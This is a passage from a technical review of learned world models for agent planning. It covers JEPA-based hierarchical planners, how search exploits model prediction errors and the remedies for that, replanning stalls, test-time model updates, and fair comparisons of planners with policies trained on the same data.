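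The generators move the camera but cannot simulate what other objects will do. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about moving objects fell from 85.0% to 69.6% with one generator and 60.9% with the other, even though its overall accuracy rose. Searching further helped only while the generated images stayed reliable. Accuracy on real photographs peaked at two rounds of search and dropped slightly at three, but it was still rising at three rounds on synthetic indoor scenes, which resembled the generator's training data.

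### When the agent decides whether to simulate

WebDreamer and MindJourney run a fixed program that simulates every time. An agent could instead call the simulator as a tool when a decision looks difficult. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine vision-language models on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

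| Model | Tasks in which it called the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

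Access to perfect predictions lowered average success for six of the nine models. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and their gains were small. Instructing the agents to simulate before every action made results even worse. Accuracy hardly changed on questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator. The GPT and Qwen models called it in fewer than 10% of cases, and GPT-5 never called it.

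Some agents misused about 15% of the predictions. In the action tasks, they replanned repeatedly without making progress, misread the results or lost track of the goal. Tasks with more calls also had lower success rates, but the calls may not be the cause, since difficult tasks probably prompt more of them.

These results don't contradict WebDreamer's. WebDreamer's program simulates several options, scores them all and executes the best, while Qian and colleagues' agents received each prediction as more text and had to decide how to use it. The agents often simulated a single idea to confirm it, which can't reveal a better alternative. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, roughly as WebDreamer does, but they did not test whether this would help their agents.

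The results are harder to apply to the strongest models of late 2026, all of which are newer than the ones tested. Better models may use a simulator more sensibly, and the small gains of the GPT-5 models are weak evidence of this. They may also need it less. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 86% of the SAT questions without a simulator, slightly more than o1 did with MindJourney's imagined views. The two test set-ups differ, since GPT-4o alone scored 71% in one and 60% in the other, but a newer model may already achieve part of the video generator's 2025 gains without a simulator.

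## How model errors mislead a planner, and the remedies

A wrong prediction misleads a planner when it changes which action scores best. Small errors can grow over a long rollout, and a search can choose actions whose results the model overestimates. The world can also change after training, which makes even a good model wrong.

### Errors that grow over a rollout

After the first step of a rollout, the model works from its own predictions. If it places a block 2 mm too far to the left, it predicts the effect of the next push from that wrong position, and may predict that the block turns clockwise when it would really turn counterclockwise. As the errors grow, the predicted states also become less like the training data, which makes the next predictions worse.

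*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) bounds what this costs a planner in a deterministic world. For a plan of $T$ steps, the expected loss compared with the best plan is at most

$$2Tc\sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ is the model's training risk for the action it predicts worst and $c$ is a constant. Doubling the length of the plan doubles the bound, and the risk must fall to a quarter to make up for it.

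A planner can avoid much of this error growth by predicting in fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces HWM, which pairs a short-step model with a long-step one. To predict two seconds of a robot arm's movement, the short-step model needs up to 16 predictions and the long-step model one. The short-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the long-step model beyond a second and a half.

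HWM plans at two levels. An encoder first learns to compress a sequence of movements into a macro-action, which is four numbers on the robot arm. The high-level planner uses CEM to find macro-actions that lead to the goal image. The first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for a low-level planner, which searches for movements to reach it. Both levels replan as new observations arrive.

The hierarchy also helps when the robot has to move away from its goal first. To put a cup on a plate, for example, an arm must reach for the cup before the scene looks any more like the goal image. In the tests by Assran and colleagues, people had to supply V-JEPA 2-AC with images of the intermediate stages. HWM generates its own subgoals. The table compares the two systems when each gets only the final image.

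| Task on a real arm | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup (50 trials) | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box (50 trials) | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer (35 trials) | 30% | 70% |

The one-level planner used the same low-level architecture and training data, so the difference comes from the hierarchy. On Push-T with goals 75 steps away, adding the hierarchy to DINO-WM raised success from 17% to 61%, and larger one-level models still did worse. The two-level planner also needed as little as a third of the computation. Its remaining failures on the robot were mostly near misses and errors in judging depth, which suggests that the subgoals lack some detail needed for precise movements.

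### Separate levels of detail

HWM's two models share one latent space, so the long-step model has to predict details that are hard to get right, such as the position of a walking robot's legs several seconds ahead. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. Each level takes steps twice as long as the level below, and its encoder learns to leave out whatever its predictor can't predict at that timescale.

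In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The higher levels of a three-level H-JEPA kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs. This H-JEPA reached the goal in 73% of trials, compared with 18% for a flat LeWorldModel. A three-level planner with one shared latent space, as in HWM, reached the goal a little over half as often as H-JEPA.

One experiment tested how much the more abstract latent space contributes by keeping the low-level search and changing only the distance to the goal, which was measured at a higher level. This reached at most 22% with the three-level model, so most of the gain also required subgoals. Subgoals make progress easier to measure because, along an expert's path, the distance to the next subgoal falls steadily, while the distance to the final goal often stalls or rises.

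More levels don't always help. On Push-T, the three-level model performed poorly at every budget, probably because many recordings were too short to train its top level. The higher levels also dropped little detail in the manipulation tasks, where everything moves at similar speeds.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces macro-actions with random noise. Its system, ID-WM, has a high-level diffusion model that turns the current state and a noise vector into a state the agent could reach within 25 steps. Different noise vectors produce different states, so the planner uses CEM to search for a sequence of vectors that ends at the goal. The states in that sequence serve as subgoals, and the planner uses a low-level world model to find the actions that lead from one to the next.

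The paper reports a 135% improvement over single-level MPC. This is a relative gain, from an average success rate of 41% to 96% across six settings. Nearly all of it comes from Push-T, since the single-level planner already succeeded in 97% of maze trials and 88% of trials in a two-room task. The models in these tests also worked from exact positions. When they had to work from images, Push-T was much harder:

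| Distance to the goal | DINO-WM | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

The hierarchies clearly help with distant goals, but their ranking is less certain. In its own paper, HWM scores 78% at 50 steps and 61% at 75. These scores are better than ID-WM's here, so the test setups must differ in ways that affect the results.

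### How a search exploits the model

Even random search tends to select candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and the model's error on each score is random with a standard deviation of 1. The best score will be about 3.2 too high, and the error will be larger if the search includes more candidates.

Gradient descent can also move towards an error. In the earlier example, a point starts at 0 and a planner chooses two actions to take it to 3. Suppose there is now a wall at $x = 2$ that is missing from the model. The planner chooses actions that add up to 3 and predicts a cost of 0, but the point stops at the wall and the true cost is 1. The difference is the model's optimism, $\epsilon$:

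$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a).$$

With the same starting point and step size as before, gradient descent gives:

| Update | Planned end | Predicted cost | True cost | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |

The planner changes the actions in the direction

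$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla C_{\text{true}} + \nabla \epsilon.$$

The first term lowers the true cost, and the second raises optimism. Only the first term matters until the plan reaches the wall. Beyond the wall the true cost is flat, so further updates only raise optimism.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a trained three-level H-JEPA on Visual AntMaze. They stopped the planner's gradient search at different points and executed the resulting plans from the same 720 saved simulator states. The executed error, the squared latent distance between the state the robot reached and its subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout, and optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

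Some of the planner's subgoals were inside the maze's walls. Liu and colleagues decoded the subgoals into maze coordinates for tasks that the planner solved in some runs and failed in others. In failed runs, 2.34% of the subgoals were inside a wall, compared with 0.89% in successful runs.

### Using the model to choose, not to search

A model that misleads a long search can still be good at comparing plans. For example, if it underestimates every plan's cost by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. Liu and colleagues tested this by executing eight plans from each of three sources at 300 saved states. The first source was gradient search, which was run eight separate times to produce eight winning plans. The second was action sequences recorded from similar states in the training data, and the third was a network that had learned to propose actions for a given goal.

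| Source of candidates | Rank correlation with real results | Executed error of the model's choice | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but those actions weren't chosen with the goal in mind, so even the top-ranked ones ended far from it. The learned proposals gave the best results because they were aimed at the goal and the model could still distinguish better ones from worse. The near-zero correlation for gradient search may partly be due to selection. Each candidate was already the result of a search for low predicted cost, so the remaining differences in their scores may be mostly error.

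One remedy, CriticJEPA, leaves the world model unchanged and trains a proposal network for each level of the hierarchy. Without using rewards, each network learns to produce the actions in a recorded segment, given the segment's final state as the goal. When the agent acts, each network proposes many plans, and the planner uses the world model to predict their outcomes and pick the best. The planner can also refine the proposals with a few gradient steps, using a penalty that keeps each plan close to the original proposal.

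The researchers tested three separately trained world models on Visual AntMaze, with 450 trials per method on the standard tasks and 150 on new ones:

| Method | Standard tasks | New tasks | Computation per episode (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| CriticJEPA, no gradient steps | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
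| CriticJEPA, five gradient steps | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

Comparing proposals therefore made a large difference on this task, and a little refinement helped further. In a separate test with one of the models, success rose from 84.0% without refinement to 94.7% with two gradient steps, then fell to 90.7% with twenty.

On the cube task, by contrast, a single proposal succeeded every time, while H-JEPA's search succeeded about half the time. The proposal network is a goal-conditioned policy, and on this task it worked best without the planner. Five gradient steps reduced success from 100% to 92% with the two-level models, although the planner also had fewer candidates to choose from in that test. On Push-T, comparing and refining proposals raised success from 34.7% for a single proposal to 57.3% with two-level models, but only from 18.0% to 22.7% with three-level models.

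*WARP-JEPA* (2026) similarly uses networks to propose plans at each level and a frozen H-JEPA to select among them. Both methods, like best-of-$K$ selection, can fail when the candidates are too similar for the model to distinguish, as happened with Cosmos Policy.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Another way to limit exploitation is to penalise suspicious plans. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds a second level to LeWorldModel. Liu and colleagues note that CEM exploited the high-level predictor, and that *Mind the Gap* countered this by keeping the search closer to the training data. ID-WM penalises noise vectors with unusually large entries, because such noise was rare in its diffusion model's training and the model may turn it into a state the agent can't reach.

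An older remedy uses several models. PETS, which Chua and colleagues published in 2018, trains an ensemble of networks on different samples of the same data. The networks tend to agree where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. PETS runs each candidate through different networks and averages the predicted rewards, so a plan that only one network favours no longer scores so well. Later methods added an explicit penalty for disagreement. A planner can do this by minimising

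$$\bar{C}(a) + \kappa\,\sigma(a),$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average predicted cost, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the ensemble, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the example with the wall, suppose two of four models have learned that the wall is there. For a plan that aims at 3, the four predicted costs are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so with $\kappa = 1$ the plan's estimated cost is 1, which happens to be the true cost. LOOP's safety limit is stricter because it uses the highest prediction.

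If no recording shows the wall, all four models may leave it out and predict the same cost of 0. An ensemble can detect only errors that its members don't share. It also multiplies the computation, and a strong penalty can rule out good plans just because they are unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, so their results don't show whether a penalty would have made H-JEPA's long search useful again.

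A developer can also train the model to compare actions better. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) trains the model on pairs of futures that begin in the same state. Success on a two-room navigation task rose to 100%, from 86% with LeWorldModel, but the gains on Push-T were no larger than the variation between training runs.

### What frequent replanning hides

Replanning corrects many bad choices, so an agent's success rate is a poor guide to the quality of its model. Zhang and Li (2026) measured success and model quality separately in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, first released as ARC-Bench. Using published versions of DINO-WM and of the model by Terver and colleagues, they executed the candidates that the planners had considered.

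The results below are for the model by Terver and colleagues on PointMaze, in which the agent moves a ball through a small maze. Each number comes from 144 episodes. The small search scored 320 candidates per plan, and the full search scored 9,000. The last three rows describe the candidates in the final round of CEM when the agent planned only once.

| | Small search | Full search |
|---|---|---|
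| Success with replanning | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Success with one plan | 61.8% | 77.1% |
| At least one final candidate would succeed | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| The top-scoring candidate succeeds | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| A random final candidate succeeds | 34.0% | 76.9% |

With replanning, both searches succeed about 90% of the time, even though they work very differently. After the small search, choosing by score is useful but misses more than a third of the available successes. After the full search, the top-scoring candidate does no better than a random one.

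The score is still useful in a full search. It guided all 30 rounds of CEM and raised the success rate of even a randomly chosen candidate from 34.0% to 76.9%. By the last round, the remaining candidates were similar, and the score no longer distinguished those that would work from those that wouldn't.

Replanning helped less on Push-T. A small search with replanning succeeded in 36.1% of episodes, while a single plan from a full search succeeded in 67.4%. The small search had usually failed to find any successful candidate, and replanning couldn't make up for that.

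Zhang and Li also tested whether the wrong rankings came from the predictions or the latent distance. They replaced each predicted outcome with an image of the real one and scored it in the same way. On PointMaze this removed about nine-tenths of the loss from choosing badly, so most of that loss came from prediction errors. The same change removed less than a tenth of the loss on Push-T, where the latent distance was the main cause. Hu and colleagues prove a bound with one term for how poorly latent distance matches real distance and another for prediction error, which is the only term that better predictions can reduce.

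Zhang and Li trained two new scorers, one for each of these tasks. Both ranked a fixed set of candidates better than latent distance did, but neither raised the success rate. In addition to the usual success rate, the researchers recommend reporting ranking quality and the success rate without replanning.

### Planners that get stuck

Replanning can't correct an error if nothing changes between one plan and the next. When the point reaches the wall at 2, the planner predicts that moving 1 to the right will reach the goal. The point pushes against the wall and stays at 2, so the planner makes the same plan again.

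*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) tested a JEPA planner on pushing tasks and found that it usually failed by stalling, meaning that the block stayed in place while the model kept predicting progress. The planner uses gradient descent and starts each search from the unused part of its previous plan. Stalls made up at least 96% of the failures in 12 of 15 settings. They were just as common with familiar shapes and clean images, so unfamiliar conditions can't be the main cause.

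In most of these settings, the pusher barely moved either. It moved a little and came back, leaving the scene unchanged, so the planner produced almost the same plan again. CEM broke this cycle because it draws new random candidates each time. The pusher then kept moving, but the block still stayed in place in at least 90% of the failures examined.

The model's predictions were a large part of the problem. At 101 stalls, Lee and colleagues compared the planner's choice with 51 simple plans, using both the model and the real simulator. Where one of the simple plans would have succeeded, the planner never ranked it above staying put when it used the model's predictions. With correct predictions, it would have done so in 58% of these cases in one setting and 77% in another. In the rest, the latent distance would still have misled the planner.

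They tested two ways to break the cycle without changing the model's weights during the task. Random re-initialisation starts each search from a random plan. The other method, a residual memory, stores the model's error after each action:

$$r_t = z_{t+1} - f(z_t, a_t).$$

When the planner evaluates a similar action from a similar state, it adds the stored error to the model's prediction. At the wall, the model predicts 3 but the point stays at 2, so the stored error is −1. The next time the planner evaluates the same push, it corrects the prediction to 2, so the push no longer appears to make progress.

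Before deployment, the researchers also trained the model further on the planner's own attempts in separate episodes, including those where it stalled. The table compares the two methods, both with this extra training, against AdaJEPA, which updates the model's weights as the agent acts. After each short sequence of actions, AdaJEPA takes one training step on the five most recent transitions. It restores the original weights at the start of every episode.

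| Test | Original planner | Residual memory | Random re-initialisation | AdaJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block, seen in training | 53.3% | 78.7% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
| I-shaped block, new | 26.0% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Square block, new | 23.3% | 36.0% | 42.7% | 36.7% |
| Standard Push-T | 64.0% | 80.7% | 69.3% | 84.0% |

On average across these tests, each method recovered about 80% of AdaJEPA's gain, so much of the benefit of updating a model during a task may come from breaking a repetitive loop rather than from learning about new conditions.

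The remedies don't help every planner. The memory added little when the planner used CEM, and neither method helped DINO-WM. In one maze, the model correctly predicted that the agent would stay where it was, but every simple way forward first increased the latent distance to the goal. When the block was recoloured red, the encoder lost much of the information about its angle, and no change to the planning loop could restore it.

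### Updating the model when the world changes

A change in the world can make a good model wrong everywhere. For example, a worn motor may respond late, or a new gripper may slide where the old one held. The agent can learn about such changes without rewards or labels because it observes the result of every action. Planning also helps it collect useful data, because the planner is likely to try actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, and the results reveal those errors.

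*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating a model over many episodes. It starts with a LeWorldModel and a small network that predicts the task's score from a latent state, both trained before the change. While the agent acts, only the part that predicts the next latent state keeps learning. After each action, the encoder turns the new image into a latent state, and training moves the prediction closer to it.

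Keeping the encoder fixed gives the predictor a stable target and rules out collapse. The score network also stays fixed, so any improvement in planning must come from better predictions.

The model predicts in blocks of five actions, but JEPA-TTT starts a training example at every action, which yields about five times as many examples as starting one per block. It keeps all the examples and trains on random samples of them, updating the weights at most once each time the agent plans. The updated weights carry over from one episode to the next.

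The researchers made two changes to the dynamics in each of four simulated environments. They rotated the directions of actions, for example, or altered how a block responds to contact, or delayed the effect of a command. The agent then had 500 episodes to adapt, and the researchers tested it every 50 episodes on 100 separate ones. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| | Average best score | Average score over all 500 episodes |
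|---|---|---|
| Original model, no updates | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| JEPA-TTT | 0.678 | 0.571 |

The best score was 153% higher than the original model's, and planning improved under all eight changes. Error in predicting five blocks ahead fell by an average of 83%. Under six of the changes, the best score came close to or slightly exceeded that of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes in the changed world. The best score is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the highest of ten test results for each change, but the average over all 500 episodes, which avoids this bias, still more than doubled.

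Carrying the weight updates over from one episode to the next mattered most. In a controlled comparison, a version that reset its weights after each episode reached a best score of 0.289, compared with 0.729 for one that kept them. JEPA-TTT also beat AdaJEPA under every change, but this comparison favours JEPA-TTT because a permanent change helps a method that keeps its updates. AdaJEPA normally plans towards a goal image, and the researchers had to adapt it to use their score network.

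Five hundred episodes is a lot of practice for a physical robot, which may drop or break things while its model is still wrong. The tests also covered only one lasting change at a time. Zhang, Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the updated model still works if the old conditions return, and they note that continued training may make it worse under those conditions. A change in appearance would be a different problem, because the encoder that supplies the training targets would itself be wrong.

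## Planners and policies trained on the same data

A planner that recovers from its model's errors may still do worse than a policy trained on the same recordings. Most comparisons so far can't show whether it does. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner, handled most objects better than Octo, a policy, but their pretraining was very different, so planning may not be the reason.

### What a fair comparison needs

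The planner and the policy should learn from the same recordings, and researchers should put similar effort into tuning each one. A learning rate that suits one dataset can fail on another, so a method tuned for every dataset has an advantage over one left at its default settings. If the planner picks from several candidates, a control should pick from the same candidates without predicting their outcomes.

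The tests should cover both familiar and new tasks. MuZero's search added little on most of the tasks it had trained on, and Fast-WAM did about as well as models that generate the future on familiar tasks but fell behind on unfamiliar ones. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes tests of this kind, but they compare world models with each other, not with policies. Each model trains on one base dataset, then plans with the same CEM search on both the original tasks and versions with shifted goals.

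Jena and colleagues define the advantage of prediction as the gain in task success over a matched direct policy when both act in the same environment and respond to what happens there. They recommend measuring it separately for each ability, because looking ahead should help more when objects are hidden or the task is long. Of the 160 benchmarks in their survey, 138 accept any kind of policy but don't compare predictive policies with direct ones, and 11 more make only a partial comparison.

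The other 11 may not all be explicit comparisons. The survey's breakdown by ability marks seven benchmarks as explicit comparisons, but five of those score only predictions or answers, without an agent acting. The four benchmarks that turn predictions into actions don't yet compare planners with direct policies on each ability. For now, the best evidence comes from individual studies.

### Two rooms and a door

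*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one planner with five methods that train a policy, using 23 reward-free datasets from two simple navigation environments.

Their planner, PLDM, learns a JEPA world model and searches with MPPI. Its cost adds up the latent distance to the goal over every predicted step, so it favours plans that get close early. The other five methods don't plan with a world model:

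- GCBC treats a later state in a recording as the goal and imitates the actions that led there.
- GCIQL estimates how useful each action is for reaching a goal and trains a policy to prefer useful ones.
- CRL learns which goals are reachable from a given state and trains its policy on that.
- HIQL trains one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them.
- HILP learns a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. It then trains a policy to move in any direction through that space.

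In the first environment, a dot moves around two rooms connected by one door and must reach a point in the other room within 200 steps. The standard dataset has 3 million steps, split into episodes of 91 steps. In each episode, the dot moves in roughly one random direction rather than heading for a goal, and about 35% of the episodes happen to pass through the door. In another dataset, every episode stays within one room.

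| Method | Standard data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner, PLDM, ranked last among the methods compared when the training data was good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from good trajectories because it is trained to predict the effects of actions rather than which actions to take.

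The ranking changed when the data got worse. With only a few thousand steps of experience, PLDM still succeeded almost half the time and did better than every policy, while HILP needed more data than the others. In another set of recordings, the dot chose a new random direction at every step, so it mostly stayed near its starting point. The two farthest points of an episode were about 10 pixels apart on average, compared with 28 in the standard data. PLDM and HILP performed best when trained on these recordings, and also when trained on episodes of only 16 steps, although the longest trips in the test take about 90.

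The other four methods probably all failed because they take their training goals from the same recording as the starting state. If every recording covers little ground, a distant goal is out of distribution. A world model can learn from these recordings because it only has to predict what each action does.

In this environment, Sobal and colleagues adjusted PLDM's learning rate and the weights in its training loss for individual datasets, but left most of the other methods' settings at their defaults. The extra tuning could explain part of PLDM's lead on the small datasets, but it can't explain why PLDM came last with good data.

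### Joining recordings without a planner

Stitching means combining parts of different recordings into a route that none of them contains. It is a common argument for planning, since a world model can string together steps learned from separate episodes. HILP is a strong counterexample to this argument because it doesn't search when it acts, yet it got a perfect score without any recordings through the door and beat the planner by 66 percentage points.

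The planner's lead over the other policies is also less certain than it looks. Across three training runs, PLDM averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and HIQL averaged 26.3% with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. With that much variation, three runs are too few to show which of the two is better.

HILP's advantage may come from measuring distance in steps. A planner that minimizes ordinary latent distance can run into a wall when the door is off to one side. If the distance reflects travel time, reducing it leads the planner through the door, and a policy can learn to do that before test time.

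HILP must also have generalised, because no recording connects the two rooms. Sobal and colleagues credit the structure of its latent space, but this is a hypothesis. A useful test would be to give PLDM's planner HILP's distance measure and see whether the planner's success rate rises. HILP's result shows that stitching does not require planning, but a planner with a better distance measure might do just as well.

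### A reversed task and unfamiliar mazes

PLDM did better than HILP when the task changed. In a chasing game, a second dot took the shortest path towards the agent, which had to keep away from it for 100 steps. Sobal and colleagues reused the models already trained on the standard data. They reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so that the planner maximised the distance to the chaser, and reversed the direction in which HILP's policy should move. PLDM escaped more often and kept farther from the chaser.

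The researchers left out the other four methods because those can only reach goals, not avoid them. They could still have steered such a policy by repeatedly giving it a distant point as its goal. But choosing good points would require accounting for where the chaser was going, which is a small planning problem.

Planning showed its clearest advantage in the second environment, where a ball rolls through mazes on a four-by-four grid. The agents trained on random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and then had to navigate mazes they had never seen. Every dataset had a million steps, so agents that saw more mazes had less experience of each one. PLDM generalised well even from five mazes. The policies did much worse, and their success fell further as the test mazes became less like the training ones.

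All six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time when trained and tested on the same single maze, but the policies' behaviour didn't carry over to new layouts. A wall stops the ball the same way in every maze, while the best direction from a given square depends on the whole layout. HILP's learned distance has the same weakness, because moving one wall can change the number of steps between many pairs of squares.

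This comparison is also fairer than the one in the two rooms, because the researchers tuned all six methods for the maze datasets. PLDM may still have had an advantage, because its latent state for the mazes is a grid that preserves the layout of the image, and its predictor applies the same local calculation at every position. That suits a world in which walls move but work the same way everywhere. The experiment doesn't show how much of PLDM's lead came from this design and how much from planning.

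### Harder bodies and objects

A rolling ball is among the easiest bodies to predict, because each action is just two numbers and the ball can't fall over or drop anything. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to physical robots, though they expect the lessons about data quality to hold.

PLDM seems to lose its lead on harder tasks. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) tested planners on OGBench, a public set of recordings for goal-reaching. Its tasks include guiding a four-legged robot through mazes and using a robot arm to move cubes, handle several objects in one scene and solve button puzzles. PLDM, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 all scored zero on 12 of the 13 datasets that use images. The five trained policies averaged between 6.0% and 27.5% over all 13.

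The exact zeros call for some caution because Hu and Xu ran these planners as baselines for their own method, and a plain LeWorldModel reached the goal in 18% of trials in a similar maze for a four-legged robot in the H-JEPA experiments. Still, these results don't suggest that a planner like PLDM beats a policy when the goal is far away and the task involves a legged robot or objects.

Hu and Xu's own planner, VPFlow, did beat the policies on average. It searches near the actions of a trained policy, and its world model learns only to predict how far each state is from the goal. If the goal is $d$ steps later in the recording and every step before it costs 1, the target value is

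$$V = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 10 steps away has a value of about −9.6 and one 100 steps away has a value of about −63, so the value reflects travel time, as HILP's distance does. On 17 datasets with exact positions, VPFlow averaged 63.2%, while GCIQL, the best of the five policies, averaged 32.9%. On the image datasets, VPFlow averaged 37.6%, and CRL, the best policy there, averaged 27.5%.

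CRL still scored higher in the image-based mazes, 68.2% to 61.0%. The comparison also left out hierarchical policies such as HIQL, which does very well in mazes.

A world model can also be used to choose between policies. In *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained six policies on the same OGBench recordings and froze them. At each decision, their system simulates every policy in a learned model, scores the predicted states with one shared value function, and runs the best-scoring policy for a few steps.

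Across 18 datasets with exact positions, the system succeeded 58% of the time. The best single policy for each dataset, which the researchers picked with hindsight, averaged 44%. On a task with two cubes, success rose from 36% to 69%. In one episode the system used HIQL to move the empty gripper to the next cube and GCIQL to grasp and place it. The system gained little in the maze for a four-legged robot, where it scored 91% and HIQL alone scored 90%. On one task with three cubes it did worse, scoring 1% against the best policy's 5%.

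### Several agents and worse data

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for extra candidates, which most studies of this kind omit. Its tasks need several agents to act together, such as units in a StarCraft battle or two controllers that each move some of a robot's joints. A frozen policy proposes eight sequences of joint actions, with one action per agent at each step. A world model trained on the same recordings as the policy predicts the team's total reward over at most eight steps of each sequence. The agents carry out the first joint action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then plan again.

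The researchers compared this with taking a single sample from the policy and with choosing one of the eight at random. They did so in 30 settings, each a task combined with recordings of a certain quality. These five show how much the results vary:

| Task and recordings | Single sample | Random choice of eight | Model's choice of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out over targets, medium | 54.0 | 51.5 | 84.7 |
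| Chase in a group, random | 24.5 | 31.1 | 49.2 |
| Group task in a larger world, medium | 136.5 | 130.9 | 132.4 |
| StarCraft, eight units, poor | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Ant robot with two controllers, good | 2,391 | 2,741 | 2,406 |

Planning beat the single sample in 26 of the 30 settings and random choice in 23. A random pick from eight independent samples performs the same on average as a single sample, so any gap between those two columns is noise. On the ant robot with good recordings, that gap is 350 points, far more than the 15 that planning appeared to add. The results together are more convincing than any single row, since 23 wins out of 30 would be unlikely by chance.

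A comparison with random choice doesn't rule out that a simpler score would have worked as well, so Zou and colleagues gave the same candidates to two scorers that don't predict future states. One estimates the value of the next action, and the other directly estimates the total reward of a sequence. The world model had the highest average in all ten settings where they compared the three.

The headline average gain of 22.0% over a single sample is raised by one setting, where the score rose from 1.4 to 4.5, a gain of 223%. Without that setting, the average falls to about 15%. Adding up the scores within each family of tasks before comparing them gives gains of 14.4% for the simple particle worlds, 7.7% for the ant robots and 2.8% for StarCraft, where many policies were already close to the maximum.

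Percentage gains were larger with worse recordings, averaging 2.6% with each task's best recordings, 14.9% with middling ones and 50.8% with the worst. The last average includes the setting with the 223% gain and falls to about 29% without it. Part of the trend also arises because scores without planning are lower with worse recordings, so the same improvement is a larger percentage. On the StarCraft map with eight units, planning added about 0.4 points with both the best and the worst recordings, which was a 2% gain with the best and about 6% with the worst.

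In some tasks, though, the gain also grew in absolute terms. In the group chase, it rose from 1.1 points with expert recordings to 24.7 with random ones. This fits what Sobal and colleagues found in the two rooms. A policy trained on poor behaviour tends to reproduce it, while a world model trained on the same behaviour can learn to predict what better actions would have led to.

To test the model's ranking in five settings, Zou and colleagues returned the simulator to a saved state and carried out all eight candidates. The model picked the best one only 27.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. It was much better at ranking recorded sequences that began in different states, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, against 0.32 for candidates from the same state. A planner has to compare candidates from the same state, so a test on recorded sequences alone would have overstated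 the model's ability.

### A policy that has planned in the same model

The policies that Sobal and colleagues tested were all trained without a world model. A policy trained inside the planner's own model would be a stronger baseline. Alver and Precup worked out when a planner and such a policy should differ. They started by comparing a simple planner, which improves on a fixed policy by one step of lookahead, with a method that plans in the background until it finds the best policy for the model.

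Inside the model, the background planner's policy always does at least as well as the test-time planner's. If the two policies rank in the same order in the real world, background planning is at least as good there too. If the order is reversed, the test-time planner is at least as good, because the misleading model has moved it less far from its original policy.

Alver and Precup compared test-time planning with background planning in a small grid world, using ten hand-made models. The first and worst model put the goal in the wrong place, and each later model moved it closer to the right one. Test-time planning did better with the first five models, and background planning did better with the other five. When the model is good, a test-time planner can still match background planning if it searches further and builds on a policy that keeps improving.

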